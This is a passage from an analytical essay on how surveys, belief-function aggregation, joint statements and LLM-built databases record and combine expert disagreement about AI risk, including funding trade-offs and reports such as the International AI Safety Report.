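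Bates accepted that this was the biggest limitation but thought the correlations between people's answers were too weak to overturn the result. Multiplying each respondent's own answers from the survey tests this directly, and gives an arithmetic mean of about 17.3% and a geometric mean of about 2.3%. Mixing respondents' answers therefore seems to have almost halved the arithmetic mean, although gaps in the data may explain part of the difference. The low-risk tail remains in this check, but readers shouldn't rely much on the exact share of "low-risk worlds".

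Bates also asked for single probabilities, not ranges, so the results don't show how unsure each respondent was. Someone who answers 50% may think disaster is as likely as not, or may be torn between a view on which it is almost certain and one on which it is almost impossible.

### Belief and Plausibility

Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, wants experts to report this kind of ignorance separately. He introduces the idea in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and don't know what is on the other three. What can you say about the next roll?

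You know that at least one of the six sides has a star. Lohn calls this share, 17%, the Belief in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it. You also know that two sides are blank, so at most four can have a star. The Plausibility of a star is therefore four in six, or 67%, the share that the evidence doesn't rule out. Someone who assumes that stars are as common on the hidden sides as on the visible ones would give a probability of one in three.

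Lohn records this as a triplet, [C, N, I], whose numbers add up to one. C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C plus I. When there is no ignorance, Belief, Plausibility and probability are equal.

For AI risk, Lohn proposes asking experts for the probability of a catastrophe and also how strong the evidence is for and against it. The answers could reveal a different disagreement from the one the probabilities suggest. In one of Lohn's examples, the sceptics' 0.1% comes from [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's 25% from [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups think the evidence for catastrophe (the first number) is equally weak, but the sceptics see substantial evidence against it (the second number) and the concerned group sees hardly any.

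Lohn doesn't claim that the groups think this, and nobody asked them the extra questions. The example still shows what a funder could learn by asking. If two groups disagree only about the case against catastrophe, more evidence about the case for it may not be the best way to bring them closer to agreement.

The conversion between triplets and probabilities is less convincing. Lohn divides C by C plus N, which gives one in three for the die. The brief also says that ignorance works like a 50% prior, but if each hidden side has a 50% chance of a star, the probability is 42%. The gap is much larger for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], another triplet that Lohn offers for the concerned group. The formula gives 25%, while splitting the ignorance equally gives 49.9%. For [0.25, 0, 0.75], the formula gives 100%, although the expert is three-quarters ignorant. An organiser should therefore ask for the probability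 and the triplet separately instead of calculating one from the other.

### Combining triplets with Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule combines evidence from independent sources. Suppose the first expert has evidence only for catastrophe, with the triplet [0.25, 0, 0.75], and the second has evidence only against it, with [0, 0.5, 0.5]. The table shows the product of each part of the first triplet and each part of the second, leaving out the zeros.

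| | Second expert: no catastrophe (0.5) | Second expert: ignorance (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First expert: catastrophe (0.25) | 0.125, conflict | 0.125, catastrophe |
| First expert: ignorance (0.75) | 0.375, no catastrophe | 0.375, ignorance |

Where one expert has evidence and the other is ignorant, Dempster's rule keeps the evidence. Where the two contradict each other, it counts the product as conflict, which is 0.125 here. It then discards the conflict and divides the remaining values by 0.875 so that they sum to one. The result is about [0.14, 0.43, 0.43], with a Belief of 14% and a Plausibility of 57%.

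Discarding the conflict can give absurd results when the experts strongly disagree. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh made this problem famous with an example about medical diagnosis, adapted here to AI. Suppose two experts are predicting the cause of the first AI catastrophe. One gives 99% to misaligned AI and 1% to an industrial accident. The other gives 99% to a human takeover and 1% to an industrial accident. The accident is the only cause that both consider possible, and the product of their probabilities for it is 0.01%. Dempster's rule discards the other 99.99% as conflict and gives the accident a probability of 100%, even though both experts think it is very unlikely.

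Much of the trouble comes from assigning exactly zero to some outcomes. If each expert moves five percentage points from their favourite cause to ignorance, the rule gives about 48% each to misaligned AI and human takeover, and 1% to the accident. This result is far more reasonable, but about 90% of the original total was still conflict. A record should report that figure beside the result, because the final triplet doesn't show it.

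The brief's appendix works through two alternatives. Yager's rule counts conflict as ignorance instead of discarding it. In the accident example, it assigns 0.01% to an accident and 99.99% to ignorance, which avoids false confidence but gives a funder almost no information. For the two triplets in the table, it produces [0.125, 0.375, 0.5], with a Belief of 12.5% and a Plausibility of 62.5%.

The other alternative is logarithmic pooling, a version of the geometric mean, which Lohn recommends when experts have interpreted the same evidence differently. It fails on the triplets in the table because one expert has zero certainty of no catastrophe and the other has zero certainty of catastrophe. Both products are therefore zero, and the result is [0, 0, 1], which means total ignorance, even though each expert had some evidence. In the accident example, it fails in the same way as Dempster's rule.

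The analyst also has to decide how to treat the probability that an expert leaves unexplained. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe but don't say what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

| How the analyst treats the remainder | Dempster: Belief | Dempster: Plausibility | Yager: Belief | Yager: Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | 32% | 100% | 32% | 100% |
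| All certainty of no catastrophe | 4.2% | 4.2% | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | 7.8% | 58% | 7.6% | 59% |

The same two answers can produce a Belief between 3% and 32%. In the first row, the combined Belief is higher than either expert's because the rules treat their answers as independent evidence for the same conclusion. But if both experts have read the same essays, this counts one argument twice. Combining ten experts at 15% each in this way would give a Belief of 80%, even if all ten were repeating one person's reasoning. Organisers should be very reluctant to assume independence, because AI safety is a small field.

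Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with strange and varied results is an important shortcoming. People may also be worse at judging Belief and Plausibility than probability, since they have had less practice. Lohn mainly wants to help people think and talk about risk, and doesn't claim the method is more accurate. The two extra questions can serve that purpose even if nobody applies Dempster's rule to the answers.

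### Whether a decision needs one probability

A Bayesian, who represents all uncertainty with probabilities, would reply that a funder eventually has to act. In the earlier funding example, alignment was the better grant only if the probability of misaligned AI takeover was above 15%. Suppose the funder has only a Belief of 14% and a Plausibility of 57%. The threshold is between these numbers, so they don't settle the choice. If the funder acts on the Belief, they will fund work to prevent human takeover, and if they act on the Plausibility, they will fund alignment. Either way, the funder acts as if the probability were on one side of 15%.

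Elkin and Pettigrew describe a related approach in which a group's opinion is a range of probabilities. For the two experts, the range would run from 0.1% to 25%. This avoids inventing a compromise, but it leaves the funder with the same difficulty. The range also depends only on the two most extreme answers, so it would stay the same if another hundred experts all said 5%.

The Bayesian can also account for ignorance without Belief and Plausibility. If each hidden side of Lohn's die has a 50% chance of a star, the probability of rolling a star is 42%. Turning over one hidden side would change it to 50% or 33%. With all three visible, it would be between 17% (the Belief) and 67% (the Plausibility). Ignorance therefore determines how far the probability could move as evidence arrives. It affects how much to pay to see the hidden sides before betting, but not how to bet if they stay hidden.

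This reply is right about decisions that can't wait, and Lohn's proposal still includes the probability question. But readers of a public record face different decisions and trust different experts, so they need the separate inputs more than they need a final number from one organiser. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of Belief and Plausibility, agrees that they suit the way people summarise evidence.

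Plausibility can also mislead as a headline figure, because it is high for almost anything that nobody has studied, including the possibility that AI will prevent a catastrophe. It therefore gives little help in choosing between neglected risks, which weakens Lohn's suggestion that high values could motivate more aggressive policy.

### Three ways to show the spread

An organiser can avoid pooling and show every answer, for example as dots on a line. The estimates from the twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, so they would need a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale, everything below 1% would look like zero. But a logarithmic scale makes 10% and 20% look close together, although they are on opposite sides of the 15% threshold. Drawing the threshold on the chart would solve this by showing that nine reviewers are below it and three above, which neither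 the median nor the mean reveals.

Clusters are easier to read when there are hundreds of answers, and they can show which beliefs go together. A chart that showed what the sceptics and the concerned group each expect from AI, beside their 0.1% and 25%, would be much more informative than the average of 12.6%. But the clusters may result from the organiser's choices. The adversarial collaboration deliberately recruited people with opposing views, so the gap between its groups doesn't show that few experts hold views in the middle. A chart of clusters should show how many people are in each, how the organiser formed them and how much their members disagree.

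A funder facing a specific choice can compare the options separately under each view. The table does this for the earlier funding example, treating 0.1% and 25% as estimates of the probability of misaligned AI takeover. It assumes half the money achieves half the gain.

| Grant | Gain if the sceptic is right (percentage points) | Gain if the concerned expert is right (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
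| All to alignment | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| All to preventing human takeover | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Half to each | 0.076 | 0.20 |

If both experts are equally likely to be right, preventing human takeover has the highest average gain, at 0.15 percentage points compared with 0.126 for alignment. Using the arithmetic mean of 12.6% leads to the same choice. But putting everything into alignment loses 0.149 points if the sceptic is right, and putting everything into preventing human takeover loses 0.10 if the concerned expert is right. To minimise the largest possible loss, a funder would put about 40% into alignment and the rest into preventing human takeover, which limits the loss to 0.06 under either view.

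The table also shows the value of settling the disagreement first. A funder who knew which expert was right would choose the better grant each time, for an average gain of 0.20, a third more than the 0.15 available without knowing. Research that reliably settled the question would therefore be worth up to a quarter of the budget. This supports Bates's advice that funders should spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, provided such research is possible.

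Making the decision this way takes more information than most elicitations collect, including how much each grant would reduce each risk. A survey organiser can't do this for every reader, but can publish the individual answers so that funders can do it themselves.

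## Joint statements and consensus reports

Experts who disagree can also try to write a text they all accept. Unlike a pooled probability, a text can include their reasons. But like an average, it can hide disagreement, because people with very different views may all be willing to sign a sentence containing "plausible" or "some experts".

### The ideological Turing test

In Alan Turing's test, a machine tries to pass as a human in a written conversation. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed an ideological version in 2011, in which a person tries to pass as someone with the opposite view. Suppose sceptics about AI risk each write a page explaining their scepticism, and worried researchers each write a page pretending to be sceptics. Other sceptics then guess which pages are sincere. If the worried researchers understand scepticism well, the judges will do no better than chance. A judge who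 reads 20 pages, each as likely to be sincere as fake, would then get about 10 right. A judge would get 15 or more right by luck only about 2% of the time, so a score that high suggests that the impostors misunderstood something, or at least used the wrong jargon.

A simpler version is to summarise an opponent's view and ask whether they would accept the summary as their own. Because people will accept a vague summary, it should also be specific enough that those who disagree with the view would reject it. For example, every worried researcher would agree that AI could be dangerous, but so would many sceptics.

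### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two widely read works from April 2025 give conflicting forecasts of how quickly AI will change the world. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, predicts that AI will transform the world within a decade, with progress accelerating sharply once AI systems automate AI research. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect gradual change like that brought by electricity or the internet.

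That November, the two teams published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) trace it to a two-day workshop in July, where Kapoor, Larsen and the researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then wrote a first draft from his conversations with both sides, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

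The essay lists 11 points of agreement. Five are forecasts, including that AI will be at least as important as the internet. The other six are about alignment and policy, and include the claims that developers haven't solved alignment and that AI systems should not control critical systems autonomously.

Some of the agreement comes from the wording. Both teams signed the claim that strong AGI, defined roughly as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply, will probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely". Their median dates were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. "Probably" therefore covers both a person just above 50% and one who is nearly certain. It was useful to print the medians beside the claim,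 because readers might otherwise think the two teams had similar timelines.

The essay also sets out several disagreements:

| Question | Authors of *AI 2027* | Authors of *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | More likely than not within a decade | Not soon, because building it requires feedback from the real world, which limits the pace |
| What if AI automates AI research? | Progress accelerates dramatically | Other bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, limit the gains |
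| What do benchmark scores show? | Some are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research | High scores don't mean that the underlying job will be easy to automate |
| How much does alignment matter? | It is extremely important for strong AGI, because other controls will fail | It is helpful, but other controls will help manage AI's effects |
| When will AI stop failing at simple tasks, such as booking a flight? | Plausibly within five years and probably within ten | Probably much later |

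A funder can use the agreement on policy without deciding which team is right. Both teams would welcome independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. But they may agree that something is worth funding and still disagree about how much to spend on it. Both call alignment research important, yet the fourth row of the table suggests they would divide a budget differently between alignment and other controls.

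### What would change their minds

Kapoor and Narayanan say their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. They also think they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems recursively improve themselves.

Another test has an earlier deadline. In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a forum discussion, a commenter reports that Narayanan would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. It is hard to judge whether OpenClaw, open-source software that acts as a personal assistant, meets this condition. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research, count OpenClaw and its derivatives among the fastest-growing open-source projects in history, but they also report that doubts about agents'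 reliability are holding back adoption. Narayanan's test needs measurable criteria, such as a list of errands and a maximum failure rate.

The *AI 2027* authors don't name an event that would refute their view. A reader of the essay asked each side what observable evidence from the next two or three years would most change its mind. The reader also asked whether AI could automate 60% to 70% of AI research tasks without causing the rapid acceleration that the *AI 2027* authors expect, because humans would still have to supply the creative ideas. If AI systems automated all of AI research and progress hardly accelerated, the main mechanism in *AI 2027* would have failed, but the authors could still explain away a partial result.

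The two sides predict much the same next few years, so ordinary benchmark results won't show which is right. The short-range questions in the 2022 forecasting tournament had the same problem. The teams planned to keep working together on measures that would distinguish their two predicted futures in advance.

### Did either side pass the test?

The joint essay does well on the simpler version of the ideological Turing test. Each team approved the description of its own view, and most of the descriptions are specific enough that the other team would refuse to sign them. The essay doesn't show that either team could have described the other's view, because each could correct its own part. Carlini's first draft would be better evidence, because the number of changes each team made to it would show how well he had understood them both.

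The *AI 2027* side described the other side's views less accurately when it wrote alone. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* attributes six theses to Kapoor and Narayanan, including "That we shouldn't prepare for risks that are insufficiently immediate." They would probably refuse to sign that thesis as written, because in the joint essay they support research on aligning future AI systems and want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion (a rapid gain in capability as AI systems improve themselves). The list was part of a rebuttal, so AI Futures Project had less reason to be charitable. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another.

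### Who has the last word in the International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park called for a shared scientific account of advanced AI and its risks. The second edition of the resulting *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chairs the writing team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. Senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations then comment on a consolidated draft. The writers use the comments "where appropriate".

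The government nominees advise but don't have a veto. Under the procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair tries to get them to agree, and decides if they can't. Nominees who still disagree with the near-final version can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. The British government wrote these rules for the first edition and planned to review them before any later one. In July 2025, its *International AI Safety Report* page still presented them alongside its plans for the second edition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe a more collective arrangement, in which the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content and the chair had ultimate responsibility.

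Only the nominees have the right to a printed dissent. Kapoor helped write the 2026 edition, Narayanan was a senior adviser, and Lifland reviewed it informally. People from both sides of the joint essay could therefore influence the wording, but none of them could record a dissent in a footnote. Their names are not endorsements either, because a disclaimer says the report may not represent the views of any contributor, including the chair, or of the governments that supported it. The Singapore Consensus describes the report as "backed by 29 national governments", which readers could easily mistake for agreement with the report's contents.

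The UK government said that practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had inspired the report's principles. But in the IPCC, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. This gives governments a stake in the result but also lets a few of them hold up a sentence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes a compromise for a United Nations panel, in which an advisory council could change the wording by a two-thirds vote. It also provides for notes of dissenting opinions.

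### Four futures for 2030

On the disputed question of AI progress to 2030, the report states that progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, and that there is "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely". It illustrates the range with four scenarios from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, which Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

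| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Passenger aircraft speeds after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take people a month | Moore's law |
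| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work at or above human level, guided by broad goals | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

A reader who is told only that all four scenarios are plausible can't tell how many experts expect each one. All four could be plausible if 94 out of 100 experts expected progress to continue and two expected each of the other outcomes, or if 25 expected each. A funder would plan very differently in the two cases.

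Hobbs and colleagues gave no probabilities because they judged that the evidence couldn't rule out any of the four, and because the experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the rate of progress. "Little expert consensus" can describe this kind of uncertainty or a dispute between confident camps. If each expert is unsure, the remedy is better evidence about AI progress, whereas opposing camps first need to find out why they disagree.

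The time limit is also vague. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that, at the current rate, AI will be able to complete software tasks that take people "multiple days" by 2030. The choice of date may be the only reason this sounds like the scenario in which progress slows. Their trend starts with tasks that take people about 30 minutes, which AI systems completed 80% of the time, and the task length doubles every seven months. Counting from the end of 2025, it reaches about 58 hours (seven working days) at the start of 2030 and about 190 hours (slightly more than a working month) at the end of that year.

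The evidence in the report also predates December 2025. In May 2026, METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours for the Mythos preview, which the seven-month trend would have reached only around the first half of 2027. One model's result doesn't rule out a later plateau, but 3.1 hours is now a better starting point than 30 minutes for weighing the four scenarios.

The paper is more informative on a narrower question. It reports a pilot study of the chance that AI progress over the next few years would compress the gains of 2018 to 2024 into two years. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters gave 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% when they assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. These figures show who disagrees, by how much and what might change their minds. The scenario of accelerating progress would be much more useful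 if figures like these accompanied it.

### What the climate panel's fixed terms would add

The IPCC gives its authors a fixed vocabulary for probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% to 100% |
| Very likely | 90% to 100% |
| Likely | 66% to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0% to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0% to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0% to 1% |

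In these terms, the AI experts in the pilot study thought the rapid compression "unlikely", and the superforecasters thought it "very unlikely". "Plausible" would fit both estimates, as well as an estimate of 60%.

The IPCC also grades the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, its authors can report those grades without giving a probability. This would suit the question of AI progress to 2030, because readers would learn that the experts disagree and lack evidence, which the word "plausible" doesn't convey. But the IPCC's terms record an author team's joint judgement and don't show how many people hold each view, so they would complement a survey of experts, not replace it.

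Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that some experts consider this implausible while others think it likely enough to deserve attention. They cite six sources for the view that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible and four for the view that they are not. These counts don't measure how common either view is. The AI Impacts surveys give a better idea, because they report what share of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

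The passage is better on the reasons for the disagreement, which it traces to three questions: what AI systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities harmfully, and where people will deploy them. These are useful candidate cruxes, and researchers could ask experts about each one separately, as Carlsmith did with his premises.

The report's description of the sceptics is too narrow to pass an ideological Turing test. It gives them two arguments, that AI will never develop the necessary abilities and that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. Kapoor and Narayanan might accept part of the second, but they don't claim that strong AGI is impossible. They think the need for real-world feedback will slow its development. Elsewhere, the report comes closer to their position when it describes researchers who think organisations and regulators take years to adapt however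 fast the technology improves. A sceptic who read only the discussion of loss of control could reasonably complain that it omits the main reason for their view.

### The Singapore Consensus

The International AI Safety Report mostly describes evidence and makes no policy recommendations. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues wanted the Singapore Consensus to complement it by identifying the research that most needs doing. Singapore hosted the conferences that led to the Consensus in April 2025 and May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 version, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, Huawei and several government safety institutes.

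The drafters aimed to "synthesise points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". They started with research proposals from the International AI Safety Report and similar documents. They sent a draft to a steering committee of 14 people and to everyone attending the conference, then revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments.

The process resembles a Delphi study in some ways, but its description doesn't mention anonymous answers, ratings or votes. If answers weren't anonymous, company employees may have kept some objections to themselves. Without ratings, the drafters decide which points count as broad consensus.

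The 2025 edition sorted research into risk assessment, development and control. In 2026, the drafters added societal resilience as a fourth area because misuse and accidents had shown that prevention alone wasn't enough. They also called three problems critical: the growing misuse of AI, the safety of powerful models that anyone can download, and AI systems that undermine human oversight.

The policy summary covers seven areas, from cyberattacks to child safety, and lists the research that experts consider most urgent in each. It doesn't rank the areas or divide a budget between them. For example, it includes both harder tests of AI's cyber abilities and better screening of DNA orders, but offers no guidance to a funder who can afford only one. Experts can agree more easily when they don't have to give up one area to fund another, as in O'Brien's survey, where each research area had its own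 imaginary $10 million.

The drafters also made agreement easier by excluding policy research. The limit is sensible for a technical document, but it leaves out the governance and advocacy work that people at the Summit on Existential Security most wanted to expand. A participant who thought an international treaty would do more good than any technical project could approve every priority on the list and still disagree with the others about where the money should go.

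Minority views are hard to find. The account of the process doesn't mention footnotes for dissent, and the list of contributors doesn't show what each person supported. One priority, for example, is using non-agentic AI (systems that don't act on their own in pursuit of goals) as a safer check on AI agents. Bengio, who sat on the steering committee, founded LawZero, which works on such systems. The idea may be excellent, and its inclusion doesn't mean that he pushed it through, but readers can't tell whether 80 contributors considered it a priority or only eight.

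The same problem affects a forecast by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, who describe a "broad expectation in the scientific community" that cyber abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos will spread and cause disruption within months. More than 100 experts took part, and the organisers could have asked each for a probability and a date.

The Singapore Consensus does worst on the ideological Turing test, because its lists of priorities describe almost no opposing views for the people who hold them to accept or reject. Its section on evaluations covers the advantages and challenges of current methods but doesn't attribute a position to anyone. A researcher who thinks that safety evaluations give false reassurance and deserve less money would find some of the evidence for that view there, but not the view itself.

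The organisers could fix much of this and still publish a shared text. Contributors could anonymously mark each priority as one they would fund first, fund later or not fund, and the organisers could publish the counts. If a substantial minority objected to a priority, one of its supporters could write a paragraph explaining the objection, and the organisers would print it only once the objectors agreed that it stated their view.

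## Databases of expert positions written by language models

Asking people to approve descriptions of their views takes a lot of work, even for 100 contributors to one report. Recording views across the whole field would require reading thousands of papers, posts and interviews, and continuing to read as people changed their minds. Language models can do this reading cheaply, but they can also attribute views to people who never expressed them.

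### The Longterm Wiki

Ozzie Gooen used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write Longterm Wiki, an online encyclopedia of AI safety and related subjects. According to its *About This Wiki* page, the site is meant to help funders, researchers and policymakers decide where the next dollar or hour of research should go. Gooen also founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit that built software for forecasting and estimation.

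The wiki combines ordinary articles with data files that software can search. One file lists researchers and their positions on cruxes, another lists cruxes and the experts' positions on each, and a third lists probability distributions for important quantities. Articles can draw on these files, so correcting an entry can correct every page that displays it.

The Longterm Wiki has about 550 pages, some 80 of which describe analytical models, but only about 100 data entries for experts, organisations, cruxes and estimates combined. If the entries were split equally among these four kinds, there would be 25 experts and 25 cruxes. Recording every expert's position on every crux would then require 625 positions, each with its own source.

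The planned wiki was roughly two years' work for one person. QURI's staff in its last year was mostly Gooen, and Claude made up for the lack of staff. Gooen put the cost of a basic page at $3 to $6 and a better one at $10 to $30, so 550 of the better pages would cost at most $16,500. Paying people to check them would cost far more. If each page attributed five positions to experts and a person needed 20 minutes to trace each one, checking would take more than 900 hours, or over five months of full-time work.

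Gooen warned readers that a percentage or grade without a citation might well be a guess by Claude. Readers who miss the warning could easily mistake such a guess for a finding. He also described the wiki as somewhat opinionated, because it tries to represent roughly the median view among effective altruists and longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future). A record of other people's positions has to separate what they said from what the editor thinks.

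The wiki's quality controls don't solve this problem. An automated process scores each article on focus, novelty, rigour, completeness, concreteness and usefulness for decisions, then combines these into a score out of 100. If the six counted equally, an article with 2 out of 10 for rigour and 8 for everything else would get 70, close to the 75 given to the wiki's article on deceptive alignment (when an AI system appears aligned during training but pursues different goals once deployed). More than 20 automated rules also check for errors. The technical page describes seven of them, which cover problems such as broken links and badly formatted dollar signs, and none of the seven compares a claim with its source.

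### Tracing positions to people's own words

In his April 2023 post *My views on "doom"*, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, gave a 15% probability to a takeover by AI systems that humans build and another 7% to a later takeover by AI that those systems build. The Longterm Wiki correctly lists his total probability of AI takeover as 22%. Its summary also mentions that he distinguished takeover from extinction and considered the numbers rough.

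Christiano's profile on the same site gives a different figure, a "P(doom)" of 10% to 20%. This probably comes from a podcast interview that month, in which he gave about that chance to an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. The label "P(doom)" doesn't specify that outcome. In the post, he gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI. A reader who takes "doom" to mean any permanent loss of humanity's prospects would therefore think his estimate is less than half what it is.

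Christiano's 22% is above the 15% threshold in the earlier funding example, while the range on his profile includes values above and below it. If software used the wiki to work out which grants each expert's views support, its answer for Christiano would depend on which page it used.

Another website, *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?*, makes its attributions easier to check. It prints a quotation beside each position, with the outlet and date, and marks estimates that the editors made themselves. For example, the editors classed the view of Margrethe Vestager, then the European Union's competition commissioner, as "very unlikely". In the quotation, she says the risk may exist but "the likelihood is quite small". The label is slightly stronger than her words but captures her meaning.

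The editors also put Sam Altman under "very unlikely", but the quotation they use doesn't support that label. It is a statement he signed in May 2023, which calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability, and a person could sign it while putting the risk at 1% or at 50%. Altman may have given an estimate elsewhere, but the editors needed to cite it. Readers can quickly spot the mistake because the quotation is next to the label.

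The two figures for Christiano can't show how often the Longterm Wiki misrepresents people. Someone could estimate this by checking a random sample of its attributions. If one in 20 were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time, so 60 correct attributions would be good evidence of a lower error rate.

### After the institute stopped new work

In 2026 QURI moved into maintenance mode, so it no longer does research or develops new software. Gooen left to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. He had felt constrained by the institute's computing budget and had become more concerned that advanced AI might arrive soon. QURI no longer has any full-time employees but has enough money for at least four years of basic upkeep.

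Gooen said that three tools would keep running and two others would close. The three include Guesstimate and Squiggle Hub, which people use for calculations with uncertain numbers. He didn't say what would happen to the wiki. He had earlier described it as something between an official wiki and a personal project, which may be why he left it out.

A record of opinions becomes misleading if nobody updates it as people change their minds. Christiano's 22% was more than three years old by October 2026. A page's last-edited date doesn't show how old its numbers are, because a language model can rewrite the page without checking whether they are still current. Each position therefore needs its own record of when the person expressed it and when somebody last looked for a newer statement.

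### Sorting arguments from a podcast

The podcast study by Koçak and colleagues records people's reasons. In the first version, from December 2025, language models processed 463 episodes and extracted 1,130 conclusions about AI's risks and effects. DeepSeek and Claude each summarised what a guest had said about AI and reconstructed the arguments. GPT-4.1 then compared the results and chose one or combined them.

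The models classified every premise as one of five types. These examples come from the arguments about existential risk:

| Type of premise | Example | Speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Present fact | Existential risks allow no second chance | Roman Yampolskiy |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will arrive gradually | Yann LeCun |
| Cause and effect | Gradual development lets engineers add safeguards as they go | Yann LeCun |
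| Definition | Claims that nobody can test are speculation, not science | Marc Andreessen |
| Value | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof | Marc Andreessen |

In the first version, Koçak and colleagues found that optimists and pessimists differed mainly over causes and had no significant disagreement about moral values. On existential risk, the two sides disagreed mainly about whether designers can anticipate how an advanced system will behave or whether it will develop properties that nobody planned. On employment, they disagreed mainly about whether earlier waves of technology, which created many jobs as well as destroying them, are a good guide to AI.

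In the September 2026 version, which covers more episodes, the two sides on existential risk again disagreed more about causes than about values. To compare the arguments, the models first checked whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. If not, they looked for the premises that conflicted, then separated the root conflicts from those that depended on another conflict.

The first step is valuable because it removes disagreements that are only apparent:

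| Debate | Pairs of arguments compared | Pairs that disagreed | Share that disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 9,182 | 7,526 | 82% |
| Employment | 2,358 | 869 | 37% |
| AI companions and relationships | 1,030 | 265 | 26% |

In the employment debate, nearly two-thirds of the pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments were compatible. For example, someone can believe both that AI will create new occupations and that many of today's drivers will lose their jobs. An organiser who labelled the two speakers "optimist" and "pessimist" would waste time looking for their crux. A single conclusion can also be both optimistic and pessimistic. The roboticist Sergey Levine argued that the current danger is unreliable systems and human misuse, not systems that are too capable. The models classed this as optimistic about extinction and pessimistic about reliability.

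The thousands of pairs represent far fewer opinions, because the same argument appears in many of them. For example, pairing each of 87 optimistic arguments with each of 106 pessimistic ones would be enough to produce all the pairs on existential risk, including 40 that Koçak and colleagues dropped because both arguments came from the same person. They accounted for the repeated arguments when calculating how much of a result could be due to chance.

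The exchange between LeCun and Yampolskiy illustrates the third step. The models found seven clashes and traced four to a fifth, about whether superintelligence will arrive gradually. If the two men settled that question, their disputes about safeguards and about the right historical analogy should mostly disappear. The models classed the remaining two clashes as separate roots, but both involve Yampolskiy's premise that there is no second chance with existential risks. In one, LeCun replies that good AI systems can counter rogue ones, and in the other, that people have always developed countermeasures to new technology. Both clashes would end if Yampolskiy gave up the premise, so the number of roots can overstate how many separate questions two people need to resolve.

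### How much depends on the models

To check the method, two doctoral students themselves extracted arguments from 30 of the summaries and then reviewed the models' output. In the November 2025 output, one or both students were only partly satisfied with 11 of the 109 arguments, and they had found others that the models missed. By June 2026, the improved system had extracted 200 arguments from the same 30 summaries, and the students accepted nearly all of them without reservation.

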